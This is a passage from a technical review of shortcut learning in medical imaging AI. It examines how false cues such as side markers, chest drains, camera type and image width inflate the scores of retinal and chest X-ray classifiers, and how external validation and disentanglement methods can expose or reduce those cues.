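The most important result, that every session with type 1 disease led to a referral, still holds. There were 21 such sessions, 17 referred because of the model's score and 4 because an eye had no usable image or had not been examined. However, the lower end of the 95% interval for 21 out of 21 is 84%, not the published 94.7%, and even 84% is too high because the sessions came from only about a dozen infants. Referrals without type 1 disease were also more common than they appear. Of the 192 sessions without type 1 disease, 105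 avoided a referral, a specificity of 55%.

Derks and colleagues conclude that the model performs about as well with the new camera as with the RetCam. Their data for type 1 disease are consistent with that, but 66 infants are too few to settle it. The evidence is weaker for more-than-mild disease. Earlier work found a sensitivity of 80%, compared with 69% (41 of 59) in this study, counting automatic referrals of infants who had the disease as correct. Derks and colleagues suggest that each camera may need its own threshold.

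A threshold failed to transfer in an earlier study, *Deep Learning for the Diagnosis of Stage in Retinopathy of Prematurity* (2021). Chen, Coyner and colleagues trained one network on RetCam images from North America and another on images from hospitals in Nepal, taken with a different camera, the 3nethra. They trained a third network on both sets.

| Trained on | North American test images: AUROC / sensitivity | Nepali test images: AUROC / sensitivity |
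|---|---|---|
| North America | 0.99 / 94% | 0.96 / 52% |
| Nepal | 0.62 / 44% | 0.97 / 73% |
| Both | not given / 98% | not given / 82% |

The North American network ranked the Nepali images almost as well as North American ones, but it missed nearly half of the positive Nepali images. A lower threshold would have caught many of them. No threshold could make the Nepali network useful for screening, because its AUROC was 0.62.

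The network trained on both collections had the best sensitivity in both places. Chen and colleagues credit the greater variety of cameras and patients, which is plausible, but this network was also trained on about twice as many images. Because those images came from both sources, neither of its results is an external validation in the strict sense. Testing it on a third camera in a third country would show whether the variety helps with new cameras and patients or only with the sources used in training.

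### From accuracy to usefulness

A test on a screening service's own consecutive patients comes close to providing the evidence the service needs. If EyeArt flags 98% of referable cases in north-east London, the programme there can plan around that figure, whatever image features the software uses. But the programme can't assume the figure will hold after a software update or in another region.

Accuracy alone does not show that a system is useful. The UK NSC review found that some systems met its accuracy criteria, but that there was too little evidence on clinical effects and none on cost-effectiveness in Britain. For example, nobody has measured how human graders react when software sends them many more images of healthy eyes. The review recommends testing the better systems in the working screening service. The UK NSC (2026) does not currently recommend automated grading and opened a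 consultation on the evidence in May 2026.

A trial involving the London School of Hygiene & Tropical Medicine (LSHTM) provides better evidence of benefit. According to LSHTM's *AI screening helps more people with diabetes access sight-saving eye care* (2026), people who received AI-supported screening were almost twice as likely to attend a specialist follow-up appointment. Beijing Daily's (北京日报) *人工智能辅助筛查有助于糖尿病患者及时接受眼科诊疗* (2026) describes the trial as randomised and adds that the time between screening and the specialist visit was shorter. Attendance matters because patients who never return don't benefit from a correct diagnosis. But higher attendance doesn't show that the software reached its answers for the right reasons, since software that gave the same answers at the same speed for the wrong reasons would have had the same effect.

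None of these studies examined what the systems rely on, but the London data limit the possibilities. The same programme photographed patients with and without retinopathy under one protocol, a safeguard the autism study lacked. MONA flagged 98% of patients with moderate-to-severe retinopathy and 4% of those with none. A difference between cameras could hardly produce that gap unless staff had sorted patients by disease before photographing them.

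Systems could also benefit from subtler cues, such as the number of photographs taken. The London protocol requires four photographs per visit, but the median visit had six. If operators take extra photographs when they notice something wrong, a system that flags a visit whenever any single image looks suspicious gets more chances to flag the diseased patients. This would help the system at every clinic where operators do the same. Rerunning the systems on exactly four photographs per visit would show how much the extra photographs affect the results.

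## COVID-19 chest X-rays: when the new hospital shares the false cue

The most direct test of whether external validation exposes false cues used chest X-rays rather than retinal images. In 2020, dozens of research groups published networks that seemed to detect COVID-19 almost perfectly. DeGrave, Janizek and Lee (2020), in *AI for radiographic COVID-19 detection selects shortcuts over signal*, rebuilt such networks, tested them on X-rays from other hospitals and investigated which features they used. Some false cues stopped working at the new hospitals, but others may not have. The same could happen with any kind of medical image, including retinal photographs.

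### Positive and negative X-rays from different places

COVID-19 was new, so developers combined whatever labelled X-rays they could find. DeGrave and colleagues built their Dataset I the same way. It combined 408 COVID-positive X-rays from GitHub-COVID, a collection gathered from websites and from figures in scientific papers, with 112,120 negative X-rays from ChestX-ray14, which come from a single American hospital. Any systematic difference between the two sources therefore predicted the diagnosis, as in the autism study at Severance.

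In Dataset II, the 96,270 negative images came from one hospital (the PadChest collection), while the 1,596 positive images came from several hospitals and a later period (BIMCV-COVID-19+). Even so, the dataset looked safer because both classes came from the Valencia region of Spain and the same research team had published them.

DeGrave and colleagues kept each patient's X-rays together when splitting the data, trained networks on one dataset and tested them on both.

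| Training data | Internal AUROC | External AUROC |
|---|---|---|
| Dataset I | 0.992 | 0.76 |
| Dataset II | 0.995 | 0.70 |

The networks trained on Dataset I lost 47% of their advantage over chance (0.232 of 0.492). Those trained on Dataset II lost 60%, even though both of its classes came from one region.

A change in the task could have caused part of the drop. Images in scientific papers probably show clear signs of COVID-19, whereas the Spanish labels came from laboratory tests, so some positive patients may have had normal-looking lungs. DeGrave and colleagues therefore repeated the test, counting an X-ray as positive only if a radiologist had noted signs of the disease. The drop remained, and simpler networks did no better.

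### Finding the cues

DeGrave and colleagues first made heat maps of their networks' predictions. Some highlighted the lungs, which COVID-19 damages. Many highlighted the letters that radiographers place on an X-ray to mark the patient's left or right side, and the style of these letters differed between the sources. Others highlighted arrows from published figures, the edges of the image, or the outline of the heart.

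They then trained another kind of network to redraw negative X-rays so that they resembled positive ones, and vice versa. It made the lungs cloudier or clearer, as a radiologist would expect, but it also added or removed letters and changed the brightness of the borders. The COVID-19 networks reliably assigned the redrawn images to the opposite class, so the redrawing had changed most of the features those networks used.

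Heat maps and redrawn images suggest which features matter, but editing one feature at a time is a stronger test. When DeGrave and colleagues swapped the side markers between a positive and a negative X-ray, the negative X-ray's predicted probability of COVID-19 rose from about one in a million to almost exactly 50%. Only 4 of 1,000 random swaps of equally large patches raised it more. The positive X-ray's probability fell only from 99.995% to 98.8%, so the network must have relied on other features to classify it as positive.

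In another negative X-ray, the researchers moved the shoulders to the top corners, where they tended to be in the positive images. The network's predicted probability of COVID-19 rose from about 1 in 76,000 to 1 in 120. These edits show that the network reacted to markers and positioning in particular images, but not how much of its AUROC depended on either.

### Which cues could survive the move

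DeGrave and colleagues warn that shortcuts "may not impair performance in new hospitals". A false cue raises an external score only if the network uses the cue, the network can still detect it in the new images, and it still predicts the label in the same direction.

They showed that networks can detect two candidate cues, the patient's sex and the projection, in X-rays from almost any source. The projection is the direction in which the X-rays pass through the body, usually back to front for patients who can stand and often front to back for very ill patients. Networks trained to predict sex or projection had an AUROC of at least 0.949 on the unfamiliar dataset.

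Projection is detectable, but it probably didn't help the external scores here because the two datasets didn't share it as a cue for COVID-19. In Dataset II, 58% of the positive images and 5% of the negative ones were front-to-back, compared with 26% of the GitHub-COVID images and 40% of the negatives in Dataset I. A network that used the front-to-back view as its only sign of COVID-19 would have had an AUROC of about 0.77 on Dataset II and 0.43 on Dataset I.

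A link between sex and COVID-19 could have held at both sites, but its effect would be small. If men made up 60% of the positive patients and 50% of the negative ones at both sites, predicting from sex alone would give an AUROC of only 0.55. Age might contribute more. DeGrave told the University of Washington's Allen School that a system might judge someone to be elderly and infer that they are more likely to have COVID-19. A model that predicts blood test results by inferring age and sex has the same problem.

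Positioning is the best-supported candidate for the shared false cue. The shoulder experiment shows that a network responded to it, and DeGrave and colleagues report that average images from each source show the difference in positioning in both datasets. This makes their warning credible, but they did not measure how much of the 0.76 came from positioning.

In *Discovery of a Generalization Gap of Convolutional Neural Networks*, Ben Ahmed, Goldgof and colleagues (2021) cropped each X-ray to the lungs, which removed most of the letters and borders. They trained one network to distinguish German COVID-19 cases from American patients with other kinds of pneumonia. Its AUROC was 1.00 on other images from those sources and 0.38 on images from new ones. A score that far below 0.5 suggests that some cue the network had learned to link with one diagnosis was linked with the other at the new sources.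 A network trained on Spanish images of both classes scored 0.96 and 0.63 on the corresponding tests.

Ben Ahmed and colleagues also suggest that some false cues may carry over between sources. The Spanish-trained network correctly identified 88% of COVID-19 cases from Arkansas, compared with 68% for the German-trained one. This is weak evidence because the Arkansas collection contained only positive cases, so a network that labelled more X-rays positive everywhere would also score higher on it.

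Many COVID-19 studies took their negative images from a collection of children aged one to five, while the positive patients were mostly adults, so a network could diagnose COVID-19 from the size of the chest. An external test set built the same way, with new adult patients and other children as controls, would contain the same cue.

### A true sign and a false cue

A small example shows how much a shared cue can hide. Suppose half the cases are positive, and each image may contain a true sign of disease and a false cue. In the training data, the sign is present in 80% of positive cases and absent in 80% of negative ones. For the cue, both figures are 90%. Among cases with the same label, the sign and the cue occur independently, so their probabilities multiply.

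| Features in the image | Share of positive cases | Share of negative cases |
|---|---|---|
| Sign and cue | 0.8 × 0.9 = 72% | 0.2 × 0.1 = 2% |
| Cue only | 0.2 × 0.9 = 18% | 0.8 × 0.1 = 8% |
| Sign only | 0.8 × 0.1 = 8% | 0.2 × 0.9 = 18% |
| Neither | 0.2 × 0.1 = 2% | 0.8 × 0.9 = 72% |

The best possible model ranks the combinations by how much more common they are among positive cases than among negative ones, which is the order of the rows. It ranks "cue only" above "sign only" because the cue is more reliable than the sign in training.

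A positive case with both features outranks 98% of negative cases and ties with the other 2%. Ties count half in the AUROC, so this row contributes 0.72 × 0.99. Adding the other rows in the same way gives the internal AUROC:

0.72 × 0.99 + 0.18 × 0.94 + 0.08 × 0.81 + 0.02 × 0.36 = 0.954

At a new site where the cue is uninformative, it matches the label only 50% of the time. From the top row down, positive cases now make up 40%, 10%, 40% and 10%, and negative cases 10%, 40%, 10% and 40%. The model's ranking stays the same:

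0.40 × 0.95 + 0.10 × 0.70 + 0.40 × 0.45 + 0.10 × 0.20 = 0.650

At another new site, the cue still matches 80% of the time. The shares are 64%, 16%, 16% and 4% for positive cases and 4%, 16%, 16% and 64% for negative ones:

0.64 × 0.98 + 0.16 × 0.88 + 0.16 × 0.72 + 0.04 × 0.32 = 0.896

A model that used only the sign would score 0.80 everywhere. The last column of the next table gives the combined model's accuracy when it answers yes for predicted probabilities above 50% and no otherwise.

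| Site | AUROC, sign and cue | AUROC, sign only | AUROC, cue only | Accuracy, sign and cue |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Training source (cue matches 90%) | 0.954 | 0.80 | 0.90 | 90% |
| New site, cue shared (80%) | 0.896 | 0.80 | 0.80 | 80% |
| New site, cue uninformative (50%) | 0.650 | 0.80 | 0.50 | 50% |

The accuracy column equals the percentage of cases in which the cue matches the correct label. In training, 69% of cases with only the cue are positive, compared with 31% of cases with only the sign, so the model's yes-or-no answer always follows the cue. The sign affects only the model's confidence.

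### Reading an external score

All the model's yes-or-no answers at both hospitals come from the false cue, yet the fall from 0.954 to 0.896 looks like an ordinary drop for a model moved to another hospital. The size of the drop depends mainly on how much weaker the cue is at the new hospital, so a model can rely heavily on the cue and still show only a modest drop.

An external AUROC above 0.5 proves that a model uses a true sign only if every false cue has stopped predicting the label at the new hospital. If a false cue still matches the label 80% of the time there, a model that uses only that cue and a model that uses only the true sign both score 0.80. *AI-driven radiogenomics in gynecologic oncology*, a review, calls independent external validation "the non-negotiable minimum standard", but a model can meet that standard by using a cue that both hospitals share.

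External tests can even favour the wrong model. At the second site, the combined model scores 0.896 and the sign-only model scores 0.80, so someone comparing them there would choose the combined model. The sign-only model is better only at sites where the cue matches less than two-thirds of the time.

A large drop is also hard to interpret, because a cue that becomes uninformative stops helping the model and also pushes many cases the wrong way. When this happens in the example, the model loses two-thirds of its advantage over chance, although it still uses a sign that would give an AUROC of 0.80 by itself. DeGrave and colleagues conclude that only a minority of their networks' performance came from genuine signs of COVID-19, since about half of it disappeared and shared cues may explain part of the rest. But the networks may have learned more about COVID-19 than an AUROC of 0.76 suggests,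 or less if shared cues inflated it.

*Training certified detectives to track down the intrinsic shortcuts* (Zhang, Griner and colleagues, 2023) describes real counterparts to the two kinds of model. This Wisconsin team, which is not the Zhang group that added markers to retinal photographs, trained one network on COVIDx, a public collection pooled from many sources. They trained another on X-rays from Henry Ford Health in Michigan, where positive and negative patients came from the same hospitals during the same months.

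| Training data | Internal test | Wisconsin | Spain | Several US institutions |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| COVIDx | 1.00 | 0.60 | 0.61 | 0.57 |
| Henry Ford | 0.78 | 0.77 | 0.79 | 0.75 |

Someone choosing between these networks by internal AUROC would have picked the worse one. The Henry Ford network's score would stay steady if the network relied on a true sign of COVID-19, but also if it relied on a false cue that was equally strong at every hospital. For example, if COVID-19 patients were older than other patients at all these hospitals, some of the 0.78 could come from age.

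Zhang, Griner and colleagues also devised a way to check for particular cues in a test set. They altered the sharpness of half of a set of normal X-rays and trained a network to tell the altered images from the rest. They trained a second network in the same way for contrast. Neither network was trained to recognize COVID-19, so if one of them could separate positive from negative patients in a collection, the two classes had to differ in sharpness or contrast.

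On COVIDx, these detectors had AUROCs of 0.84 for sharpness and 0.81 for contrast. On the three external collections, all their AUROCs were between 0.45 and 0.56, close to chance. Both cues were therefore largely uninformative there, which helps explain why the COVIDx network did so badly on those collections. The detectors would miss any cue they were not built for, such as age or positioning.

### When the cue and the label disagree

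Researchers who know what the cue is and which images contain it can show that a model relies on it without finding a hospital where the cue is not associated with the label. They separate the cases where cue and label agree (positive with the cue, negative without it) from those where they conflict (positive without the cue, negative with it).

In the example, the combined model ranks every agreeing positive case above every agreeing negative one, so its AUROC on agreeing cases is 1.00. On conflicting cases, it ranks every negative case above every positive one, so its AUROC is 0.00. The sign-only model scores 0.80 on both. The contrast is just as large at the site with a respectable overall score of 0.896.

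If one case of a pair agrees and the other conflicts, both have the cue or both lack it. Only the sign can then separate them, and the model scores 0.80. With q as the proportion of cases in which the cue matches the label, the overall AUROC is the average over these kinds of pairs:

AUROC = q² × 1.00 + 2q(1 − q) × 0.80 + (1 − q)² × 0.00

Setting q to 0.9, 0.8 and 0.5 in the formula again gives 0.954, 0.896 and 0.650. In this example, Ben Ahmed and colleagues' 0.38 could arise if the cue matched the label only about 26% of the time.

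Chest drains are a well-studied example of a shared false cue. A drain is a tube that doctors insert to let air out of the chest when a lung has collapsed (a pneumothorax). A network that detects the drain is detecting a sign that someone has already made the diagnosis. Doctors everywhere treat collapsed lungs with drains, so this cue is likely to be present at a new hospital too.

In *Detecting Shortcuts in Medical Images*, Jiménez-Sánchez, Juodelyte and colleagues (2022) trained networks on CheXpert, a Stanford collection, and tested them on both CheXpert and ChestX-ray14. Each test used 300 X-rays with a collapsed lung and 300 with neither a collapsed lung nor a drain.

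| X-rays with a collapsed lung | AUROC, CheXpert | AUROC, ChestX-ray14 |
|---|---|---|
| All with drains | 0.847 | 0.811 |
| Half with drains | 0.810 | 0.744 |
| None with drains | 0.767 | 0.655 |

A developer who had only the mixed test would report a fall from 0.810 to 0.744. But the networks would be most useful for patients whose collapsed lung nobody has noticed yet, and the external score for patients without drains was only 0.655. Some of the difference might arise because drained lungs had collapsed more visibly, rather than from the drain itself.

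This comparison is also milder than a full test of agreeing and conflicting cases. None of the negative X-rays had a drain, so the cue either helped the network or was the same in both classes, but it could not mislead the network. In the worked example, the equivalent would be comparing 1.00 with 0.80 instead of 0.00. A full test would need X-rays showing a drain but no collapsed lung, for example after successful treatment.

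Pedersen, Sydendal and colleagues (2026), in *Look What the Probes Dragged In! Real-World Chest X-ray Shortcuts in MedCLIP*, did have all four kinds of X-ray, with and without a collapsed lung and with and without a drain. They trained simple classifiers on features from MedCLIP, a model trained on X-rays and medical reports, and got an AUROC of 0.840 with drains and 0.812 without. Lauren Oakden-Rayner's team had earlier found 0.94 and 0.77 with another network. The smaller gap doesn't show that MedCLIP relies less on drains. Pedersen and colleagues seem to have compared positive and negative X-rays within each group, so either everyone in a comparison had a drain or nobody did. Even a network that relied heavily on drains could score similarly in the two groups. Comparing patients who have a collapsed lung but no drain with those who have a drain but no collapsed lung would be more informative.

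Their data also show how much the method depends on accurate records. Another network had labelled the negative X-rays for drains and marked 46% of them as having one. Pedersen and colleagues checked five images themselves and found drains in three that the network had labelled drain-free.

Researchers can also balance many recorded cues at once. In *Deep learning predicts hip fracture using confounding patient and healthcare variables* (2019), Badgeley, Zech and colleagues studied a network that detected hip fractures on X-rays with an AUROC of 0.78. They then compared patients with fractures to increasingly similar patients without them.

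| Fracture and non-fracture patients matched on | AUROC |
|---|---|
| Nothing (random sample) | 0.77 |
| Age and sex | 0.76 |
| Those, plus body mass index, pain and recent falls | 0.67 |
| All of those, plus hospital variables such as the scanner and the urgency of the request | 0.52 |

With everything matched, the network did no better than chance (95% interval 0.46 to 0.58). Urgency is a plausible shared cue because doctors at any hospital may mark a request as urgent when they suspect a fracture. A network could predict urgency from the image with an AUROC of 0.79 and the scanner model with an AUROC of 1.00.

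Another group's hip fracture network still had an AUROC of 0.99 after similar matching, so matching probably doesn't always ruin a good score. However, Badgeley and colleagues had fewer variables to match on in that case.

All these comparisons need conflicting cases, which become rarer as the false cue more closely matches the label. If a cue matches the label 90% of the time, a balanced test set of 1,000 images contains 50 positive and 50 negative conflicting cases. When all the positive images come from one source and all the negative ones from another, as in Dataset I, a cue that identifies the source has no conflicting cases. Researchers then have to edit existing images or collect new ones. DeGrave and Janizek recommend in Physics World's *Machine-learning models that detect COVID-19 on chest X-rays are not suitable* that every hospital in a study contribute both positive and negative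 cases.

### Candidate shared cues in retinal photographs

Retinal photographs may also contain false cues like the chest drain in X-rays. There is evidence linking most of these possible cues to disease or age, but little or no evidence that networks use them.

| Candidate cue | Link with disease or age | Use by a retinal network |
|---|---|---|
| Laser scars | Documented | Indirect evidence |
| Pupil size and dilating drops | Documented in part | Conjecture |
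| Blur | Documented for age | Conjecture |
| Better camera for sicker patients | Conjecture | Conjecture |
| Habits of framing | Conjecture | Conjecture |

Doctors treat advanced diabetic retinopathy with a laser, which leaves scars across the retina. According to *The SUSTech-SYSU dataset for automated exudate detection and diabetic retinopathy grading*, these scars typically mean the patient has severe or proliferative retinopathy. Patients with the scars, like those with a chest drain, have already been diagnosed.

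Google researchers found indirect evidence that a network uses laser scars. In *Using a deep learning algorithm and integrated gradient explanation to assist grading*, ophthalmologists graded photographs with the help of a network's predictions, and sometimes also saw heat maps of the image areas that influenced those predictions. The maps gave extra help with proliferative retinopathy when the photograph contained features that graders often miss, such as laser scars. The maps probably highlighted the scars, but that does not show how much the network's accuracy depended on them.

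The effect could matter for screening. Suppose half the proliferative cases in a hospital's archive have scars, and a network detects all the cases with scars but only 80% of those without. Its sensitivity would be 90% there and at any other hospital with the same mix, but 80% in a screening service for people who have never had treatment. Reporting sensitivity separately for eyes with and without scars would reveal the difference.

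Laser treatment also creates conflicting cases, because it can make other lesions disappear. The grade doctors would give the photograph may then no longer match the patient's true grade, so the SUSTech-SYSU dataset puts scarred eyes in a separate category. Researchers could use such eyes to test whether a network responds to scars when little active disease is visible.

The review *Imaging Modalities Employed in Diabetic Retinopathy Screening* describes diabetes as a risk factor for small pupils, because it can damage the nerves that widen them. A small pupil can darken the edges of a fundus photograph, so a network might detect diabetes without using the retina, at any hospital. Dilating drops complicate this. In *Prevalence of eye pathology in a group of diabetic patients*, a South African clinic gave drops only when the view of the retina was poor, a policy under which a widely dilated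 pupil could indicate that the patient was difficult to photograph. No evidence shows that retinal networks use either cue.

Photographs of the front of the eye show the pupil directly, so they have allowed a partial test of whether networks rely on pupil size. *Detecting hidden signs of diabetes in external eye photographs* (2020) reports separate results by pupil size and by the presence of cataract. The network remained predictive in every group, so differences in pupil size cannot account for everything it detected. Mascara in such photographs is a documented false cue that could work at many sites. Badgeley and colleagues cite a study in which networks predicted sex partly from it.

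A network could use blur as a rough sign of age, or of anything that becomes more common with age, at almost any clinic, because older people's photographs are more often poor. *The English National Screening Programme for diabetic retinopathy 2003–2016* describes a strong correlation between age and poor image quality, with or without drops. In *Diabetic retinopathy at diagnosis of type 2 diabetes in Scotland*, patients with ungradable photographs had a mean age of 72 and higher systolic blood pressure than the others. Testing this by comparing two cameras would be difficult, because image quality often varies with the camera, as Tang found in Brazil.

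If hospitals generally photographed suspected cases with their better camera, image sharpness would predict disease at all of them. *The Scanning CONfoCal Ophthalmoscopy foR DIAbetic eye screening (CONCORDIA) study paper 1* documents that patients awaiting delayed hospital follow-up had more referable retinopathy than those in routine screening, but the two groups' clinics followed matching imaging protocols, which helps guard against this false cue. It remains a conjecture that hospitals commonly use a better camera for the sicker group.

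National programmes frame their photographs differently. Scotland usually takes one picture centred on the fovea, without drops, while England uses drops and adds a second picture centred on the optic disc. If a collection took its diseased eyes from one country and its healthy eyes from the other, framing would become a false cue, but it would not predict disease in a test within either country. Framing would be a shared cue only if photographers everywhere aimed the camera differently when they noticed disease, for example by centring the picture on a haemorrhage. This is also conjecture, but clinics could check it by comparing the position of the optic disc in photographs of healthy and diseased eyes taken by the same operator.

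## Measuring and removing camera cues inside the model

External tests miss cues that appear in both datasets. But if researchers suspect a particular cue, such as the camera, and have a record of it for every image, they can look for it without images from a second hospital. They can start by examining their image collection before training a network.

### A diagnosis in the width of the file

In *Comparative Evaluation of EfficientNet-B3, Vision Transformers, and RETFound*, Alutaibi and Alazmi (2026) pooled 11,223 photographs from three public collections (ODIR-5K, RFMiD and APTOS) and trained five networks to sort them into six diseases and normal eyes. The best network had an accuracy of 95.5%, and all five detected every case of diabetic retinopathy.

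An audit of the pool explained the perfect detection. The retinopathy photographs were 1,024 pixels wide and the others 512. A rule that used only the width correctly classified 11,221 of the 11,223 photographs as retinopathy or not. Source and diagnosis were almost perfectly linked, with a Cramér's V of 0.9996 on a scale from 0 (unrelated) to 1 (one determines the other). The paper traces the wide images to APTOS, but it lists only 3,662 training images for APTOS and 7,012 retinopathy images in the pool, so their origin is not fully explained.

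The networks could not use the width directly, because each photograph was resized first, but other traces of the source survived resizing. Alutaibi and Alazmi summarised each resized photograph with 22 numbers, such as its average redness and the share of the frame that was not black. None of these numbers described anatomy, yet a simple classifier used them to identify the source collection with a balanced accuracy of 97%, compared with 33% for guessing. The networks' heat maps gave no sign of these cues, because they highlighted plausible parts of the retina.

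Alutaibi and Alazmi then rebuilt the dataset from ODIR-5K alone and repeated their four checks.

| Check | Pooled collection | Rebuilt collection |
|---|---|---|
| Patients whose two eyes have different labels | 0% | 17.1% |
| Image widths | 1,024 for retinopathy, 512 for the rest | one width |
| Diagnosis predicted from colour and framing | 23.8 points above guessing | 8.2 points above guessing |
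| Number of sources | 3 | 1 |

The first check concerns the labels. In the original pool, both eyes of each ODIR-5K patient had the same diagnosis label, although eye diseases often affect one eye more than the other.

On the rebuilt collection, the averaged output of nine networks detected 80% of retinopathy cases instead of all of them. Its mean AUROC was 0.930 over the seven categories and 0.942 over the four that also appear in RFMiD. On 721 RFMiD photographs that were not used in the new training, the mean for those four was 0.978. This is good evidence that the new networks did not depend heavily on something peculiar to ODIR-5K.

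However, Alutaibi and Alazmi overstate their case when they call leakage from source to label "structurally impossible" in the rebuilt collection. Cramér's V is now 0 only because every image comes from ODIR-5K, so the source can't predict the label. They describe ODIR-5K as drawing on many hospitals and three makes of camera, Canon, Zeiss and Kowa. If one hospital treated most of the glaucoma patients, its camera could still predict glaucoma. The images' uniform width doesn't rule this out, since it presumably comes from resizing. The 8.2 points that remain may reflect real effects of disease on colour, or a camera cue within ODIR-5K.

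The checks were also incomplete. The width check covered only the first 400 of 5,911 images, and the colour check used a random sample of 2,200 and allowed a result up to 15 points above guessing. Alutaibi and Alazmi acknowledge that "passing it did not establish that no shortcut was present".

### Camera, age and ethnicity in the same numbers

Researchers can audit the collection to see which cues a network could learn, but to find out which it has learned, they have to examine its representation, the list of numbers it computes from each photograph before giving an answer.

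Müller and colleagues studied camera cues using 75,989 good-quality photographs of healthy eyes from EyePACS. The photographs came from 24,336 people, 71% of them Latin American, and were taken with 14 types of camera. In a collection like this, a camera's tint can become a false cue for ethnicity if hospitals with different cameras treat different groups of patients.

They divided the representation into two parts, called subspaces. In one experiment, they trained a subspace of 4 numbers to predict the patient's age group and another of 12 to predict the camera. In a second experiment, they used 8 numbers for ethnicity and 12 for the camera. This training ensures that each subspace contains information about the attribute it predicts, but it doesn't keep out information about the other attribute.

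To measure the overlap, Müller and colleagues found the 30 photographs closest to each test photograph in one subspace and predicted its camera, age group or ethnicity by a vote among their labels. The age subspace predicted the camera 28 percentage points better than chance, compared with 45 points for the camera subspace. The ethnicity subspace predicted the camera almost as well as the camera subspace did (44 points against 47), but it predicted ethnicity only 9 points better than chance, compared with 8 for the camera subspace. The ethnicity subspace therefore mostly encoded information about the camera.

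Müller and colleagues then added a penalty to the training:

total loss = classification error + λ × distance correlation

Distance correlation measures how strongly two sets of numbers depend on each other. The program calculates the distance between every pair of photographs in each subspace, then checks whether pairs that are unusually far apart in one are also unusually far apart in the other. The result lies between 0 and 1, and is 0 only if the two subspaces are independent.

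Ordinary correlation can miss a relationship that doesn't follow a straight line. Suppose one number takes the values −1, 0 and 1 equally often, and the other is its square, so 1, 0 and 1. The first completely determines the second, but their ordinary correlation is 0, while their distance correlation is 0.56.

With the penalty, each subspace still predicted its own attribute well but predicted the other attribute less well. Müller and colleagues normally set the strength of the penalty, λ, to 0.5. At 2 or more, the age subspace lost most of its information about age. They also had to process many photographs at once, because 64 were too few to estimate the dependence reliably.

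A second model could also generate fundus photographs and had a third subspace for the patient's identity. In this model, the penalty reduced camera prediction by 7 points in the ethnicity subspace and 5 points in the identity subspace. Swapping the age numbers of two photographs changed the apparent age of the generated images. A separate classifier's predictions matched the new age group 66% of the time and the original one 40%, close to the 37% expected by chance. Swapping the camera numbers sometimes altered the vessels or the optic disc, which a real change of camera cannot do, so the separation was incomplete.

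Some overlap also remained between Indian patients and one camera, the Canon CR-2 AF. Müller and colleagues attribute the difficulty to the strong link between ethnicity and camera in EyePACS. Such a link limits what any method can achieve. In the earlier example, 90% of glaucoma photographs came from camera A and 90% of healthy ones from camera B. Even if a glaucoma detector were perfect and used no camera cues, someone could guess the camera from its output 90% of the time. Researchers need test images in which camera and diagnosis are unrelated to tell whether a representation contains more camera information than the diagnosis implies.

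### Planting a cue and then reversing it

*Mitigating Shortcut Learning via Feature Disentanglement in Medical Imaging* (Müller and Berens, 2026) compares ways of removing a known cue, using handwritten digits, chest X-rays and optical coherence tomography (OCT) scans. An OCT scan is a cross-section of the retina built from reflected light.

For the OCT scans, the task was to detect drusen, and the cue was an artificial filter that removed a narrow band of detail. The filter matched the diagnosis in 95% of the training scans. A set of 1,000 would have 475 scans with both drusen and the filter, 475 with neither, 25 with only drusen, and 25 with only the filter. For the chest X-rays, the task was to detect fluid around the lungs, and the cue was the patient's sex. For the digits, the task was to tell 0–4 from 5–9, and the cue was line thickness.

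Müller and Berens tested the networks on a balanced set, where the cue was unrelated to the label, and on a reversed set, where 95% of the images had combinations of cue and label that were rare in training. A network that ignores the cue should do equally well on both.

Rebalancing, the simplest remedy, shows the network the rare combinations more often during training. Adversarial training adds a second classifier that predicts the cue from the representation, and adjusts the representation until that classifier fails. The other methods divide the representation into subspaces, as in the 2024 work, and penalise dependence between them. They measure this dependence using distance correlation, mutual information (how much one subspace reveals about the other, estimated by an extra network) or maximum mean discrepancy. The table gives AUROCs.

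| Training method | Digits, reversed | X-rays, balanced | X-rays, reversed | OCT, balanced | OCT, reversed |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 0.88 | 0.79 | 0.46 | 0.92 | 0.74 |
| Rebalancing | 0.97 | 0.88 | 0.84 | 0.96 | 0.90 |
| Adversarial | 0.96 | 0.83 | 0.64 | 0.97 | 0.93 |
| Distance correlation | 0.92 | 0.79 | 0.49 | 0.95 | 0.88 |
| Distance correlation and rebalancing | 0.98 | 0.88 | 0.85 | 0.99 | 0.98 |
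| Mutual information | 0.98 | 0.88 | 0.85 | 0.97 | 0.97 |
| Maximum mean discrepancy | 0.91 | 0.74 | 0.49 | 0.94 | 0.82 |

Mutual information and the combination of distance correlation with rebalancing performed best. On the reversed X-rays, they raised the AUROC from slightly below chance to 0.85. The combination trained much faster, taking 3 minutes on the X-rays compared with 52 for mutual information. Rebalancing alone did almost as well on the X-rays and digits but less well on the OCT scans.

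Distance correlation alone hardly helped on the X-rays. If the cue and the diagnosis match in 95% of training images, two subspaces that describe them correctly cannot be independent, so the penalty works against the task. Rebalancing removes that conflict, but this is probably not the whole explanation, because mutual information succeeded without rebalancing. The X-ray networks also processed only 50 images at a time, and even 64 had been too few in 2024.

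Müller and Berens suggest that maximum mean discrepancy may be sensitive to how the features are distributed, but it has a more basic flaw. As they use it, it measures whether the two subspaces have the same distribution, not whether they are independent. Two identical subspaces would have a discrepancy of zero while sharing all their information.

The ordinary OCT network also scored 0.99 on a test set without the filter, the same as the best methods. A clinic that photographs everyone in the same way could therefore see excellent results from a network that relies on a camera cue, because a cue that never varies cannot cause errors. The network could start making errors if the clinic bought a second machine.

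How much the remedies helped also depended on the strength of the planted link. For digits, they made little difference until the cue matched the label in more than 85% of training images. At 98%, the best of them raised the AUROC on the reversed set by 25 to 30 points. On the X-rays, several already helped at 70% to 85%. A match of 95% can occur in practice, since image width matched the retinopathy label almost perfectly in Alutaibi and Alazmi's pool.

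An artificial cue can still be a poor substitute for a real change of equipment. In *Can You Trust Frozen Hematology Foundation Models under Acquisition Shift?*, Sharma and Tapadiva (2026) tested the DinoBloom models on images of blood cells. Simulated changes in staining had little effect, but the macro-F1 of one version fell from 0.997 to 0.552 on images from a different laboratory and scanner. A new retinal camera likewise changes colour, sharpness and framing together, while the OCT filter changed only one band of detail.

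### Information that a network holds but does not use

Müller and Berens also measured how well the cue could be predicted from the subspace meant for the main task, using balanced test images, where guessing is right 50% of the time. For digits, rebalancing raised the AUROC on the reversed set from 0.88 to 0.97, but the accuracy of predicting line thickness from the digit subspace also rose slightly, from 80% to 84%. With both maximum mean discrepancy and rebalancing, that accuracy was 98%, and the AUROC was still 0.97.

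The network's answer depends on a weighted sum of the two numbers in the digit subspace. If the weights are 1 and 0, the second number can encode the thickness perfectly without affecting the answer. Finding camera information in a retinal network therefore does not show that its diagnosis depends on that information.

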